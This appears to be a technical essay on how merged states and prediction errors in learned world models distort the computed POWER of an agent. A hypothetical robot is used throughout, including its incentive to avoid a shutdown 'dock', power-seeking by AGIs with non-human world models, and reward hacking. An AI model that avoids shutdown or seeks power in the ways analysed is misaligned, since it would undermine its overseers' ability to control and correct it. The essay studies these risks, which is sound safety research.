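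The test depends on the reward function. If room C were worth 0.9, it would need its own latent state. If the dock were worth 0.8, it could join the rooms, and the model would no longer distinguish being switched off from being in a room. An encoding that had to pass for every reward function could merge nothing, since some reward function separates any two states. POWER averages over a wide range of reward functions, so an encoder that is ideal for one task may discard most of what POWER measures. (Bisimulation distance replaces this pass-or-fail test with a number for how differently two states behave.)

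Bisimulation still requires correct transitions between groups. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, require less. They start from the Bellman operator, which takes a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, and looks one step ahead:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(s, A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy takes and $S'$ is the next state. The model and the environment each have such an operator, based on their own rewards and transitions. A model is value equivalent for a chosen set of policies and functions if its operator gives the same results as the environment's for all of them. If the set includes every possible function, only the environment itself qualifies, so power in the model must also be correct. Proper value equivalence requires only that each policy have the same value from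 each state in the model as in the environment. Many inaccurate models satisfy this. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives correct values for all policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment.

A model can understate or overstate power without any loss on the task it serves. Two false models of the building, both with the correct rewards of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, illustrate this. In a one-room model, every door in the hall leads to room A. In an open-plan model, a robot in any room can move to any other, though in the real building it is stuck. Both models give every policy its correct value, because the robot earns 0.8 per step whichever room it is in. However, the one-room model gives the hall a POWER of 1/2 instead of 3/4, and the open-plan model gives room A a POWER of 3/4 instead of 1/2.

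MuZero's learned model may be of this kind. Grimm and colleagues argue that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training minimises an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. They used this connection to modify MuZero, which produced a small but significant improvement on Atari games. Whether a trained MuZero model gives correct values for many policies is a separate empirical question. Even if it did, its states and transitions would be a poor basis for calculating what a player could do under other goals.

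### What the count predicts about a planner

The robot with rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 avoids the dock whether or not the encoder merges the rooms. Counting the merged states would give even odds that it avoids the dock, but those odds apply only while the rewards are unknown. The robot therefore has a reason to avoid being switched off even if measured POWER is equal in the hall and the dock.

Over many planners, merging the three rooms into one latent state does weaken the tendency to avoid the dock, because it averages the best room's reward with the others'. Suppose designers draw rewards independently for the real rooms and the dock, and the merged state gets the average of the three rooms' rewards, as it would if a reward predictor learned from equal numbers of visits to each. A planner that maximises average reward then enters the hall in half of the draws. With a separate latent state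 for each room, it would do so in three quarters.

The latent states also limit what anyone can make the planner do. No reward over the merged states can send the robot to room B on purpose, however long the search runs. This holds for every planner that uses the encoder and requires no assumption about which goals are likely. The count doesn't measure how much control the robot gains in the building by entering the hall, because that depends on the real doors.

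### Switches and accounts outside the model

Now suppose room B contains a switch that unlocks the front door, and the encoder doesn't register the switch. Room B has the same latent state whether the door is locked or unlocked, so two plans that differ only in whether they press the switch get the same score. The front door is an unmodelled option, and the planner cannot seek it deliberately. The same is true of an online account that the robot's software could use but its model doesn't represent.

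The robot may still press the switch by accident, perhaps by brushing the wall on the shortest path to its target. It won't detect this when it replans, because the next camera frame gets the same latent state as before. Accidents can also destroy options. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies for a robot crossing a room with a vase tend to avoid immediately breaking it, because a broken vase leaves fewer possible futures. A planner whose encoder omits the vase will knock it over if that saves a step.

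Training for a task may not correct such omissions. Grimm and colleagues consider a state made up of two parts, $x$ and $y$, where the value of every policy depends only on $x$. They compare $y$ to the background of an image and point out that a model can give $y$ arbitrary dynamics without harming the plan. If money buys nothing that affects a robot's reward, the robot's account balance belongs in $y$. The balance could matter a great deal under another goal, and POWER in the environment would count it.

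Requiring a model to give correct values for all policies also limits what the model can leave out. Suppose the robot could use the account to buy a new battery, without which it would stop earning reward. Policies that buy the battery would then be worth more with a full account than with an empty one, so the model would have to distinguish the two. Resources that help with the agent's actual goal are therefore hard to omit, and these include the standard examples of power.

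In practice, though, no one trains a model on all policies. Grimm and colleagues show that if the training set omits even one deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state), and that policy is the only optimal one, the model may misjudge its value and lead the planner to something worse. A robot that has never bought anything has no experience of policies that use the account, so its model could be correct for everything the robot has tried and still leave out the most useful resource available to it.

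### Wang's argument from non-human world models

A designer can detect that an encoder omits a switch by testing it on pictures of the switch. Omissions are harder to detect if the system's whole way of dividing up the world is unfamiliar. Maomei Wang's *Will power-seeking AGIs harm human society?* (2025) raises this possibility for artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which would match people across a wide range of intellectual work.

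Wang criticises the use of the instrumental convergence thesis to argue that AGIs will seek power and could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. She argues that this reasoning often relies on an unstated assumption that an AGI will model the world much as people do. Without this assumption, it is unclear whether an AGI would pursue the kinds of power that the literature emphasises, or any familiar kind. She adds that an AGI with a non-human world model might identify kinds of power that no existing list includes, and that people may underestimate the risk from them. She therefore proposes "world model alignment" as a core part of AI alignment, alongside the better-known problem of giving systems the right values.

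POWER doesn't depend on what the states are called or how a computer stores them. If a model recorded the robot's building as a million unreadable numbers, but kept the six states apart and had the right transitions between them, the POWER of every state would be unchanged. The argument therefore applies only if the system merges situations that people distinguish, distinguishes situations that people merge, or expects different consequences from its actions than people do.

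A robot that represented full and empty bank accounts as the same would not seek one familiar kind of power. It might have every goal that money could serve and still never try to get money. To seek an unfamiliar kind of power, a system would need to draw a distinction that people ignore. Suppose it distinguishes two patterns of network traffic that every engineer regards as noise, and has learned that one of them lets it delay other programs. It could then seek that pattern for many different goals. Both cases are possible in principle, but neither follows just from a system's being artificial. Wang claims only that the usual arguments leave the matter unclear, which is a reason to be less confident in their conclusions but not to expect safety.

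### How much prediction forces models to share

One can reply that people and machines live in the same environment, and that anything which predicts it well must pick up some of the same structure. For perfect predictors this is provable in a few lines. Suppose two systems have the same sensors and actions, and each correctly predicts the probability of every future observation after every sequence of actions. Take two situations that would lead to different observations after some sequence. A single latent state gives only one set of predictions, so a system that merged the two situations would be wrong about at least one of them. Both systems must therefore keep them apart. (A related theorem covers agents that succeed at a wide enough range of goals.)

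The two systems thus share a minimum set of distinctions, however differently they encode them. A system that accurately predicts what happens when it sends a payment must distinguish a full account from an empty one, since the payment goes through in one case and fails in the other. The same goes for whether it has the right password and whether a server is on. Much of the power discussed in the standard arguments has effects like these, which anyone who tries to use it can observe. An AGI built to do office work would need many of these distinctions to do that work. This is a fairly strong reply to the suggestion that such a system might seek no familiar kind of power.

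The result weakens as its assumptions fail. A robot with only a camera may never observe anything that depends on a bank balance. A model can also miss rare events. If the switch affects one recorded transition in 10,000, a model that ignores it can be right about the other 9,999, and the error will hardly affect training. The result also requires that the model predict observations. It doesn't cover models that only have to predict their own latent states or give correct values for a task, and several current planners use models of these types.

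The reply also does much less to rule out unfamiliar kinds of power, because it sets a minimum on the distinctions a predictor must draw but no maximum. Two perfect predictors must both separate situations with different consequences, but either may split them further. People are far from perfect predictors, so a system that predicted better than they do would have to draw distinctions they miss, and it could be able to control some of them. In that case, greater accuracy would make unfamiliar kinds of power more likely.

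This makes power in the environment hard to measure, because a person has to write the list of states that the calculation uses. If the list treats the two patterns of network traffic as one state, the result is the same whether or not the system can use the difference between them. Starting from the system's own latent states would reveal more distinctions, but most would probably be like the colour of the dock's lamp, which the robot registers but cannot choose. An analyst would have to intervene to find out which of these differences the system's actions can bring about.

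## How prediction errors change the computed power of a state

A model can include every state in the robot's building and still be wrong about how the robot gets from one to another. Suppose the junction has a third exit, a passage to an annex with nine rooms. As in the hall, the robot can't turn back in the passage. In the robot's model, the passage has nine doors, and each leads to a different room where the robot can stay. In the real building, a wall closes off the annex, so whatever the robot does in the passage, it ends up at a dead end and stays there. The model and the environment both include the nine rooms and the dead end as states, so they differ only in what follows the robot's actions in the passage.

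The table shows the effects of this one error when rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. The last three rows give the share of draws in which each exit is best for a robot that maximises average reward.

| | In the model | In the environment |
|---|---|---|
| POWER in the hall | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| POWER in the passage | 9/10 | 1/2 |
| Terminal states within reach of the junction | 13 | 5 |
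| Dock is best | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| Hall is best | 3/13 | 3/5 |
| Passage is best | 9/13 | 1/5 |

In the real environment, the passage gives the robot no more power than the dock does. The model also overestimates empowerment, giving 3.17 bits when the true value is 0.

A far-sighted robot that plans with this model expects an average reward of about 0.93 (13/14) per step. In 9/13 of draws, it enters the passage and gets the dead end's reward, which averages 1/2. In the other 4/13, it reaches its intended destination and gets the reward it expected. Overall it averages 0.63, while a robot with a correct model would average 5/6. A robot whose model omitted the passage would average 4/5, so in this example omitting the passage reduces reward less than wrongly predicting the annex.

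Leaving out a real door lowers the computed POWER. An error has a larger effect when the state has few options. A false exit from the dock to room A raises the dock's computed POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, far more than a false tenth room would add to a state that can already reach nine.

The model's prediction about the wall might also be probabilistic. If each annex door has a predicted probability $q$ of leading to its room and $1-q$ of leading to the dead end, the passage has a POWER of $0.5 + 0.4q$, which exceeds the hall's 3/4 when $q$ is above 0.625. An error of one percentage point in $q$ changes the passage's POWER by only 0.004, because the robot goes through the passage once. Small errors have a larger effect when they apply at every step.

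### A bound on the error in POWER

Suppose a caretaker patrols the real building. At each step, he has a 1% chance of finding the robot in its room and carrying it to the dock for good. The model leaves him out, so its predictions for the rooms are right 99% of the time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the hall's POWER is 0.75 in the model but 0.63 in the environment, where the 1% chance of removal per step halves the hall's advantage over the dock.

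The simulation lemma limits how large such effects can be. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to work by Kearns and Singh in 2002 on efficient exploration. It compares two decision processes with the same states, actions and discount rate, and with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest difference between their expected rewards in any state. Let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest difference between their next-state probabilities, where one adds up the absolute differences over all next states. For every policy and starting state, the values in the two processes then satisfy

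$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

The lemma concerns the value of one policy under one reward function. POWER averages over many reward functions, using the best policy for each, so applying the lemma to it takes a few more steps. Here the rewards are the same in the model and the environment, so $\epsilon_R$ is zero. Let $e = \epsilon_T/2$ be the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the model and the environment in the probability of any set of next states. The caretaker makes $e$ equal to 0.01.

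Suppose two copies of the robot start in the same state and follow the same policy, one in the model and one in the environment.

1. While the copies are in the same state, their next-state distributions overlap by at least $1-e$. One can therefore link their random moves (a "coupling") so that they go to the same next state with at least that probability, without changing how either copy behaves on its own.
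2. After $t$ steps, the copies have stayed together throughout with probability at least $(1-e)^t$.
3. Copies in the same state earn the same reward. Once they separate, their rewards differ by at most 1 per step. The expected gap at step $t$ is therefore at most $1-(1-e)^t$.
4. POWER gives step $t$ a weight of $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}$, starting from step 1. The weighted sum of the gaps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-\gamma)\gamma^{t-1}\left[1-(1-e)^t\right] = \frac{e}{1-\gamma(1-e)}$$

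5. The same limit applies to the best policies. The policy that is best in the model loses at most this much in the environment, and the environment's own best policy does at least as well as that. The argument also works with the model and the environment exchanged.
6. The limit holds for each reward function, so it holds for their average. The present state's reward, which POWER subtracts, is the same on both sides.

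The POWER of any state therefore differs between the model and the environment by at most $e/(1-\gamma(1-e))$.

Lobel and Parr's theorem gives the same answer. They improve the original lemma to

$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat V^\pi(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)}$$

Setting $\epsilon_R = 0$ and $\epsilon_T = 2e$, and multiplying by POWER's factor of $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, gives the expression above. The original lemma gives $e/(1-\gamma)$ after the same substitution. It is looser because it adds another $e$ of misplaced probability at every step, so the total eventually exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two distributions still overlap, which can't fall below zero.

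| Discount rate $\gamma$ | Error per step $e$ | Limit from the original lemma | Limit from the tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The limit depends on the size of $e$ relative to $1-\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is the probability that the interaction continues for another step, the limit is about one half when the model is as likely to make an error at each step as the interaction is to end. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the limit approaches 1 for any fixed $e > 0$.

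Suppose a model computes a POWER of 3/4 for the hall and 1/2 for the dock, with $\gamma = 0.99$. If $e$ is 0.001, the hall's POWER in the environment is at least 0.659 and the dock's is at most 0.591, so the hall has more. If $e$ is 0.01, the bound doesn't determine which has more. The bound guarantees the order only if the model is wrong less than about once in 700 steps. Even then, it wouldn't settle finer comparisons, such as whether the hall has more POWER than a hall with two rooms.

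Lobel and Parr use a two-state example, much like the caretaker's building, to show that their bound is the best possible. If room A is certain to be worth 1 and the dock 0, a robot that starts in room A has a POWER of 1 in the model, and the difference from its POWER in the environment equals the bound. With independent uniform rewards, the caretaker lowers the hall's POWER by only 0.12, while the bound is 0.50. A bound of 0.50 rules nothing out with these rewards, because every state's POWER lies between 1/2 and 1.

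### Why a learned model rarely comes with a uniform error

The bound needs a single $e$ that covers every state and action the robot could use. The annex shows how demanding this is. The model is perfect everywhere except in the passage, but in the passage it puts all the probability on outcomes that can't happen, so $e$ is 1 and so is the limit for the junction. (For the hall the limit is 0, since the robot can't reach the passage from there.)

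Training gives no such guarantee. It lowers the model's average error on recorded transitions, and a robot that has never entered the passage has no records of it. The average error on recorded transitions could be zero while the largest error over all transitions is 1. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that planning inside a learned model involves no trial and error to correct such mistakes.

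Measuring $e$ directly takes a lot of data. Suppose the model predicts a single outcome for each action. To be 95% confident that a prediction fails less than once in 1,000 tries, an engineer would need about 3,000 tries without a failure, and would have to repeat this for every action in every state. This is feasible for a building with six states, but not for a robot arm with a camera, because no two frames are quite alike and the engineer could hardly ever repeat a test.

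Total variation is also a poor fit for models that predict a single latent state from a continuous range, as V-JEPA 2-AC does. If the predicted state is even slightly off, it doesn't overlap with the outcome, so the distance between them is 1, the same as if the model had predicted a different room. Lobel and Parr mention other bounds for smooth transition functions, where a small displacement now leads to a limited displacement later. Such a bound could help only if nearby states also had similar rewards, which is ruled out when each latent state's reward is drawn independently, as is usual when calculating POWER.

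A lower discount rate shrinks the limit, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* cites earlier work by Jiang and colleagues that recommends planning over a shorter horizon when data is scarce. But the calculation of power then becomes more reliable partly because it leaves out later options that it was meant to count.

### The optimizer's curse

The bound allows for errors in either direction. In practice, a planner's choice among options makes an overestimate more likely, even when each estimate is correct on average.

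Suppose someone takes down the wall, so that all nine annex rooms are real. Every door in the hall and the passage now sticks half the time, and a robot that fails to get through stays outside for good. A room is worth 1 and staying outside is worth 0, so each door has a true value of 0.5. The robot tried every door 25 times in training, and its model estimates the probability of getting through a door as the share of tries that succeeded. This estimate is unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.1. But by luck, some doors will have opened on more than half of their tries, and the planner picks the door with the highest estimate.

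Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and studied it in business decisions. They compare options of equal true value whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The highest of three estimates then exceeds the true value by 0.85 standard deviations on average, and the highest of nine by about 1.485. The errors for the doors are roughly normal, so the average excess is about 0.085 in the hall and 0.149 in the passage. With its model, the robot therefore computes a value of about 0.585 for the hall and 0.649 for the passage, although both are worth 0.5.

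Noise alone can make a planner prefer the place with more options. All twelve doors are equally good, and the robot has no goal that an extra door could serve. It still prefers the passage in about three cases out of four, because nine of the twelve doors are there and any door could have the highest predicted value by chance. An observer would see the same choices from a robot with perfect information and randomly drawn goals.

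The bias doesn't depend on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that needs only unbiased estimates. Write $v_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ for its estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i'$ the option that is really best. Then

$$\tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \tilde v_{i'} - v_{i'}$$

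The first step holds because no option is worth more than $i'$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last term averages zero, so the first term averages at least zero.

The average overestimate is close to its largest when all the options have equal true values. When the values differ, the best option tends to be chosen because it is better, and estimation errors matter less. Smith and Winkler's original figures exaggerated how quickly the overestimate shrinks as the values move apart, because of an error in their simulation. Their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the right figures for three options with evenly spaced values. If neighbouring values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 originally reported. If they are two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05.

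The options usually differ in value when POWER is computed. With reliable doors, independent uniform rewards and the same normal errors (standard deviation 0.1) in the rooms' estimated values, the hall's computed POWER is about 0.764 instead of 0.750, and the passage's is about 0.935 instead of 0.900. The inflation is much smaller than with equal values. It is still larger for the passage because adjacent values among its nine rooms are on average only 0.1 apart, one standard deviation of the error, while those among the hall's three rooms are 0.25 apart. Averaging over more reward functions doesn't remove the bias, because POWER takes the maximum for each reward function before it averages.

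These figures are small compared with the 0.4 that the false annex added to the passage's POWER. They also shrink with more data. If the robot tried each door 100 times instead of 25, the standard deviation would fall to 0.05 and the overestimates for the equal doors would halve. More trips through the hall, however, would not correct the belief in the annex.

### Correlated and pessimistic errors

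The least realistic of Smith and Winkler's assumptions here is that errors are independent. A model that wrongly predicts how well the robot's gripper turns a handle will make wrong predictions for every door with that handle. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of such correlated errors with two options of equal value, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount.

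| How the two errors relate | Chance that at least one estimate is too high | Average overestimate of the chosen option |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 75% | Half the fixed amount |
| Always the same | 50% | None |
| Always opposite | 100% | The full amount |

An error shared by all the estimates shifts them equally, so it doesn't affect which door the planner chooses. If the errors for the doors in the hall and passage each have a standard deviation of 0.1 and any two have a correlation of 0.75, the overestimates fall by half, to about 0.042 for three doors and 0.074 for nine. If the correlation is 1, the overestimates are zero.

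Shared errors can still lead to overestimates when the robot compares regions, though. Suppose all the doors in the hall share one error, and all the doors in the passage share another, unrelated error. Nine doors are then no more likely to produce a lucky estimate than three. But the robot at the junction still chooses between two noisy estimates, one for each region, and on average it will overestimate the one it picks. The false annex is an extreme case of a shared error, since a single mistake about a wall produced all nine rooms.

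Making the planner pessimistic can change its choice if the penalty grows with uncertainty. Subtracting 0.15 from every estimate would make the planner less optimistic without changing its choice, because it would still rate the passage 0.064 higher than the hall. Suppose instead that the robot has tried each hall door 625 times and each annex door only 25 times, so the standard deviations of the estimates are 0.02 and 0.1. If the planner subtracts two standard deviations from each estimate, the best hall door scores about 0.477 on average and the best annex door about 0.449. The planner now prefers the smaller set, although all the doors are still equally good.

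Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian correction, which combines each estimate with a prior expectation and gives noisy estimates less weight. (A paper on multilevel decision trees used the same kind of analysis a year later, as its co-author recalls in the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026).) If the planner chooses by the corrected values, the value it obtains should on average match the value it predicted. Ben-Haim asks where the probability distributions come from. For the doors, past doors might supply them. For the annex, the robot would need a sensible prior probability that a passage it has never entered is blocked, and it can't get one from a model that shows nine open doors with complete confidence.

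*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes MOReL, a method that builds pessimism into the transitions. Where the model is highly uncertain, MOReL replaces its prediction with a move to a terminal state. If the robot's uncertainty estimate flags the passage, the robot leaves the nine rooms out of its plans and chooses among the dock and the three rooms off the hall. This is a clear improvement if the wall is there. If the annex is real and its doors work, the same caution lowers what a far-sighted robot can expect at the junction from 13/14 to 4/5, and the nine rooms become unmodelled options. Exploration methods such as R-Max instead steer the agent towards whatever it is uncertain about. But a robot that can't leave the passage once it has entered must use its only move to find out whether the annex exists.

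## When the model and the environment rank plans differently

A planner picks whichever plan its model ranks highest, so errors in the plans' values do no harm if they leave the order unchanged. The size of the errors is a poor guide to whether the order changes. Suppose rooms A, B and C give rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 per step, the dock gives 0, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The robot is in the hall, and its model again leaves out the caretaker, who has a 1% chance per step of carrying the robot to the dock. The table gives each plan's average discounted reward per step, without a caretaker and under three possible patrols. In the mixed plan, the robot goes to room A with probability 0.6 and otherwise to room C.

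| | Room A | Room B | Room C | Mixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model (no caretaker) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.60 |
| He patrols all three rooms | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.30 |
| He patrols only room A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.30 |
| He patrols only room B | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.60 |

The model's largest transition error is 1% whichever rooms the caretaker patrols. If he patrols all three rooms, he halves every value and the order stays the same. If he patrols only room A, the robot goes there but would have done better in room B. If he patrols only room B, the robot is still right to choose room A, but the model ranks room B above the mixed plan when the mixed plan is better.

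### Exploitable pairs

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which appeared in May 2026, makes this kind of reversal the definition of model exploitation. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the total discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect when the transition function is $T$. For a given reward function and set of policies, $T$ and $T'$ are exploitable if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

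$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi)$$

If $T$ is the model and $T'$ the environment, $\pi$ is better in the model and $\pi'$ is better in the environment.

The paper's main theorem is that any two transition functions are exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open subset, unless either function is trivial or the two are equivalent. A transition function is trivial if every policy has the same value under it. Two transition functions are equivalent if they put all the policies in the same order, as the model and the patrol of all three rooms do for a robot that starts in the hall. An open subset is a region where one can change a policy's action probabilities slightly, in any direction, without leaving the region. The set of all policies, including random ones, contains such a region.

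The proof compares the direction of change in a policy's action probabilities that raises its value fastest in the model with the direction that raises it fastest in the environment. If these directions differ, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. There are no reversed pairs only if the two directions coincide throughout the region. A policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, so agreement in one small region extends to all policies, and the two transition functions are then equivalent. Few learned models will meet such an exact condition.

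The result also holds for the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best value and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, so reversals are not confined to bad or very random policies. A margin measured in the environment limits the loss. But a planner can measure it only in the model, and two plans that are almost equally good in the model may differ greatly in the environment.

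### Finite sets and reward hacking

A planner that compares a few hundred action sequences never considers an open set of policies, but the model can still rank those sequences wrongly. If the caretaker patrols only room A, the model reverses the order of two plans out of just three. Comparing fewer plans does sometimes prevent a reversal. If he patrols only room B, the model ranks the three simple plans correctly, and a reversal appears only when the mixed plan is included.

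Skalse and colleagues (2022) defined reward hacking as a reversal between two reward functions in one environment, where a proxy reward ranks policy $\pi$ above $\pi'$ and the true reward ranks it below. Reward hacking is as hard to avoid as model exploitation on large sets of policies, but a more general guarantee holds for finite sets. Apart from a degenerate case, every finite set has some proxy that reverses no pair and is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward.

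*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows by a counterexample that the same guarantee fails for transition functions. The example has two states and three policies: one earns a reward in both states, one in only one state, and one in neither. The policies rank in this order under any transitions, so no non-equivalent pair of transition functions exists. The result is limited, because no model could be exploited in this example either. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee a useful but unexploitable model on a finite set.

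A policy's value depends differently on the rewards and on the model. The value is the sum of each reward multiplied by the number of visits, so it is linear in the rewards. It depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way, and these must add up to 1, whereas rewards can be any numbers. Even so, a wrong reward can reproduce any single reversal that a wrong model causes, by rewarding each state and action according to how much more often $\pi'$ visits it than $\pi$ does. An observer therefore can't tell from one mistaken choice whether the robot had a false model or the wrong goal. However, a wrong model can't reproduce every reversal that a wrong reward causes. Suppose the reward depends only on the action, say 1 for turning left, and the choice is between always turning left and always turning right. No error about transitions can reverse the ranking of these two policies,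 but a designer could still reverse it by mistakenly rewarding right turns.

The two failures affect the robot's power differently. A robot with an accurate model and a badly chosen reward can succeed, and it then has whatever control its plan required. But if the robot exploits errors in its model, it gets less of its own reward than it could have, and it may end up at the dead end behind the passage.

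### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a tolerance. Two transition functions are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed and both gaps in total reward exceed $\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1, the total can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon. Let $e$ again be the largest total variation distance between the model's next-state probabilities and the environment's. No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible, on any set of policies, if

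$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; H(\varepsilon, e) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/e}}{2}$$

The proof uses the tight simulation lemma, which limits the difference between any policy's value in the model and in the environment to at most $B$. In a reversal larger than $\varepsilon$, the two gaps add up to more than $2\varepsilon$. Their sum also equals the amount by which the model overvalues $\pi$ plus the amount by which it undervalues $\pi'$, and neither amount can exceed $B$. So $B$ must be larger than $\varepsilon$, and $H$ is the horizon at which $B = \varepsilon$.

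Take a model that is wrong 1% of the time and a tolerance of 1, the most that the robot can earn in one step. Then

$$H(1,\,0.01) = \frac{2+\sqrt{400}}{2} = 11$$

which corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.909. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the effective horizon is 100, and the theorem rules out only reversals larger than about 50. To keep the tolerance at 1 over that horizon, the model could be wrong at most once in 9,801 steps.

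The formula can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose rooms A and B are both worth 1, and the caretaker patrols only room A, but the model places him in room B. At $\gamma = 0.99$, room A is better than room B by 49.3 in the model, and room B is better by the same amount in the environment, compared with a theoretical limit of 49.7.

Other pairs are much further from the limit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares several transition functions in a three-state example where total reward can't exceed 10. One pair had a largest transition error of 0.81 and a largest reversal of 0.66. Another had a smaller error, 0.64, but a larger reversal, 4.35. The theorem's limits for the two pairs were 8.79 and 8.52, so you couldn't tell from them which model was riskier to plan with.

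### Reversals that do not involve power

The theorem on large sets of policies proves that a reversed pair exists, but it doesn't show that a planner will choose from that pair. If the caretaker patrols only room B, the robot goes to room A and loses nothing. It loses only if the model's top-ranked plan is not the best plan in the environment. The optimizer's curse makes this more likely, since search favours overestimated plans, but only experiments can show how often it happens.

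A reversal can also occur without a difference in power. When the model places the caretaker in the wrong room, it reverses the ranking of two plans by almost the largest possible amount. Yet with independent uniform rewards, the hall has the same POWER in the model and the environment, because the caretaker patrols one of the three rooms in both.

Conversely, a model can miscalculate power even when it ranks plans correctly. The one-room model, where every door in the hall leads to room A, ranked every policy correctly on the robot's task but underestimated the hall's POWER. Because exploitation concerns one reward function and POWER concerns many, testing a model for exploitation on one task can't replace checking its power calculations.

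The false annex causes both problems. In many draws of the rewards, it leads the robot into the passage when the hall would have been better. It also gives the passage more POWER than the hall in the model, although the passage has less in the environment. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* has no theorem that covers this reversal, and it deals only with finite decision processes in which the agent observes the state.

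### Less accurate models favour shorter horizons

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, give a statistical reason to plan over a shorter horizon than the one used to measure success. They measure success with a discount factor $\gamma_{eval}$ but plan with a lower one, $\gamma$, in a model estimated from data.

They attribute this to overfitting. For fixed rewards, they count the policies that could be optimal under at least one transition function. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters, so there is just one such policy, barring ties. The set grows with $\gamma$. With 10 states and 2 actions there are 1,024 deterministic policies, and at a high enough $\gamma$ at least 256 of them could be optimal. There are then far more wrong plans that could result from chance errors in the data.

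Suppose the rewards are known and lie between 0 and $R_{max}$, and the model comes from $n$ samples of each action in each state. With probability at least $1-p$, planning with $\gamma$ loses at most

$$\frac{(\gamma_{eval}-\gamma)\,R_{max}}{(1-\gamma_{eval})(1-\gamma)} + \frac{2R_{max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|\mathcal S||\mathcal A||\Pi_\gamma|}{p}}$$

where $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal. The term on the left is the cost of being short-sighted, and it falls to zero as $\gamma$ rises to $\gamma_{eval}$. The term on the right is the cost of the model's errors, which grows with $\gamma$ and shrinks with more data.

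Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 randomly generated processes with 10 states and 2 actions, with $\gamma_{eval} = 0.99$. As $\gamma$ rose, the chosen policy kept improving in the estimated model, but in the true process it improved at first and then got worse. The best $\gamma$ was higher when there was more data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated the finding that the best $\gamma$ rises with the model's accuracy.

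The latent world model in *HaM-World* (2026) shows a similar pattern. Its planner normally looks 6 steps ahead, and the best horizon across four control tasks was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at 6 steps. The paper attributes this to compounding prediction errors, although longer sequences are also harder to search with a fixed number of samples.

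### A shorter horizon and the incentive to keep options open

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform. At the original junction, where the only exits are the dock and the hall, a robot prefers the hall with probability $1/2 + \gamma/4$. If the robot must pass through $k$ states, including the hall, before it reaches the three rooms, the probability becomes $1/2 + \gamma^k/4$.

| States before the rooms | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.909$ |
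|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.8% | 72.7% |
| 20 | 70.4% | 53.7% |

Cutting the effective horizon from 100 steps to 11 makes little difference when the rooms are close, but almost removes the preference for the hall when they are far away. The same is true of false options, so a shorter horizon also weakens the effect of a distant false annex.

A robot that cares less about distant options has less reason to avoid being switched off, but also less reason to preserve options that people will want later. The restraint may not last. A designer who chose the planning horizon purely for performance would lengthen it as the model improved, and the incentive to keep distant options open would return.

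*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, for an agent learning from a fixed dataset, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the model. As with MOReL's pessimism, the agent may pass up options that exist in the real environment.

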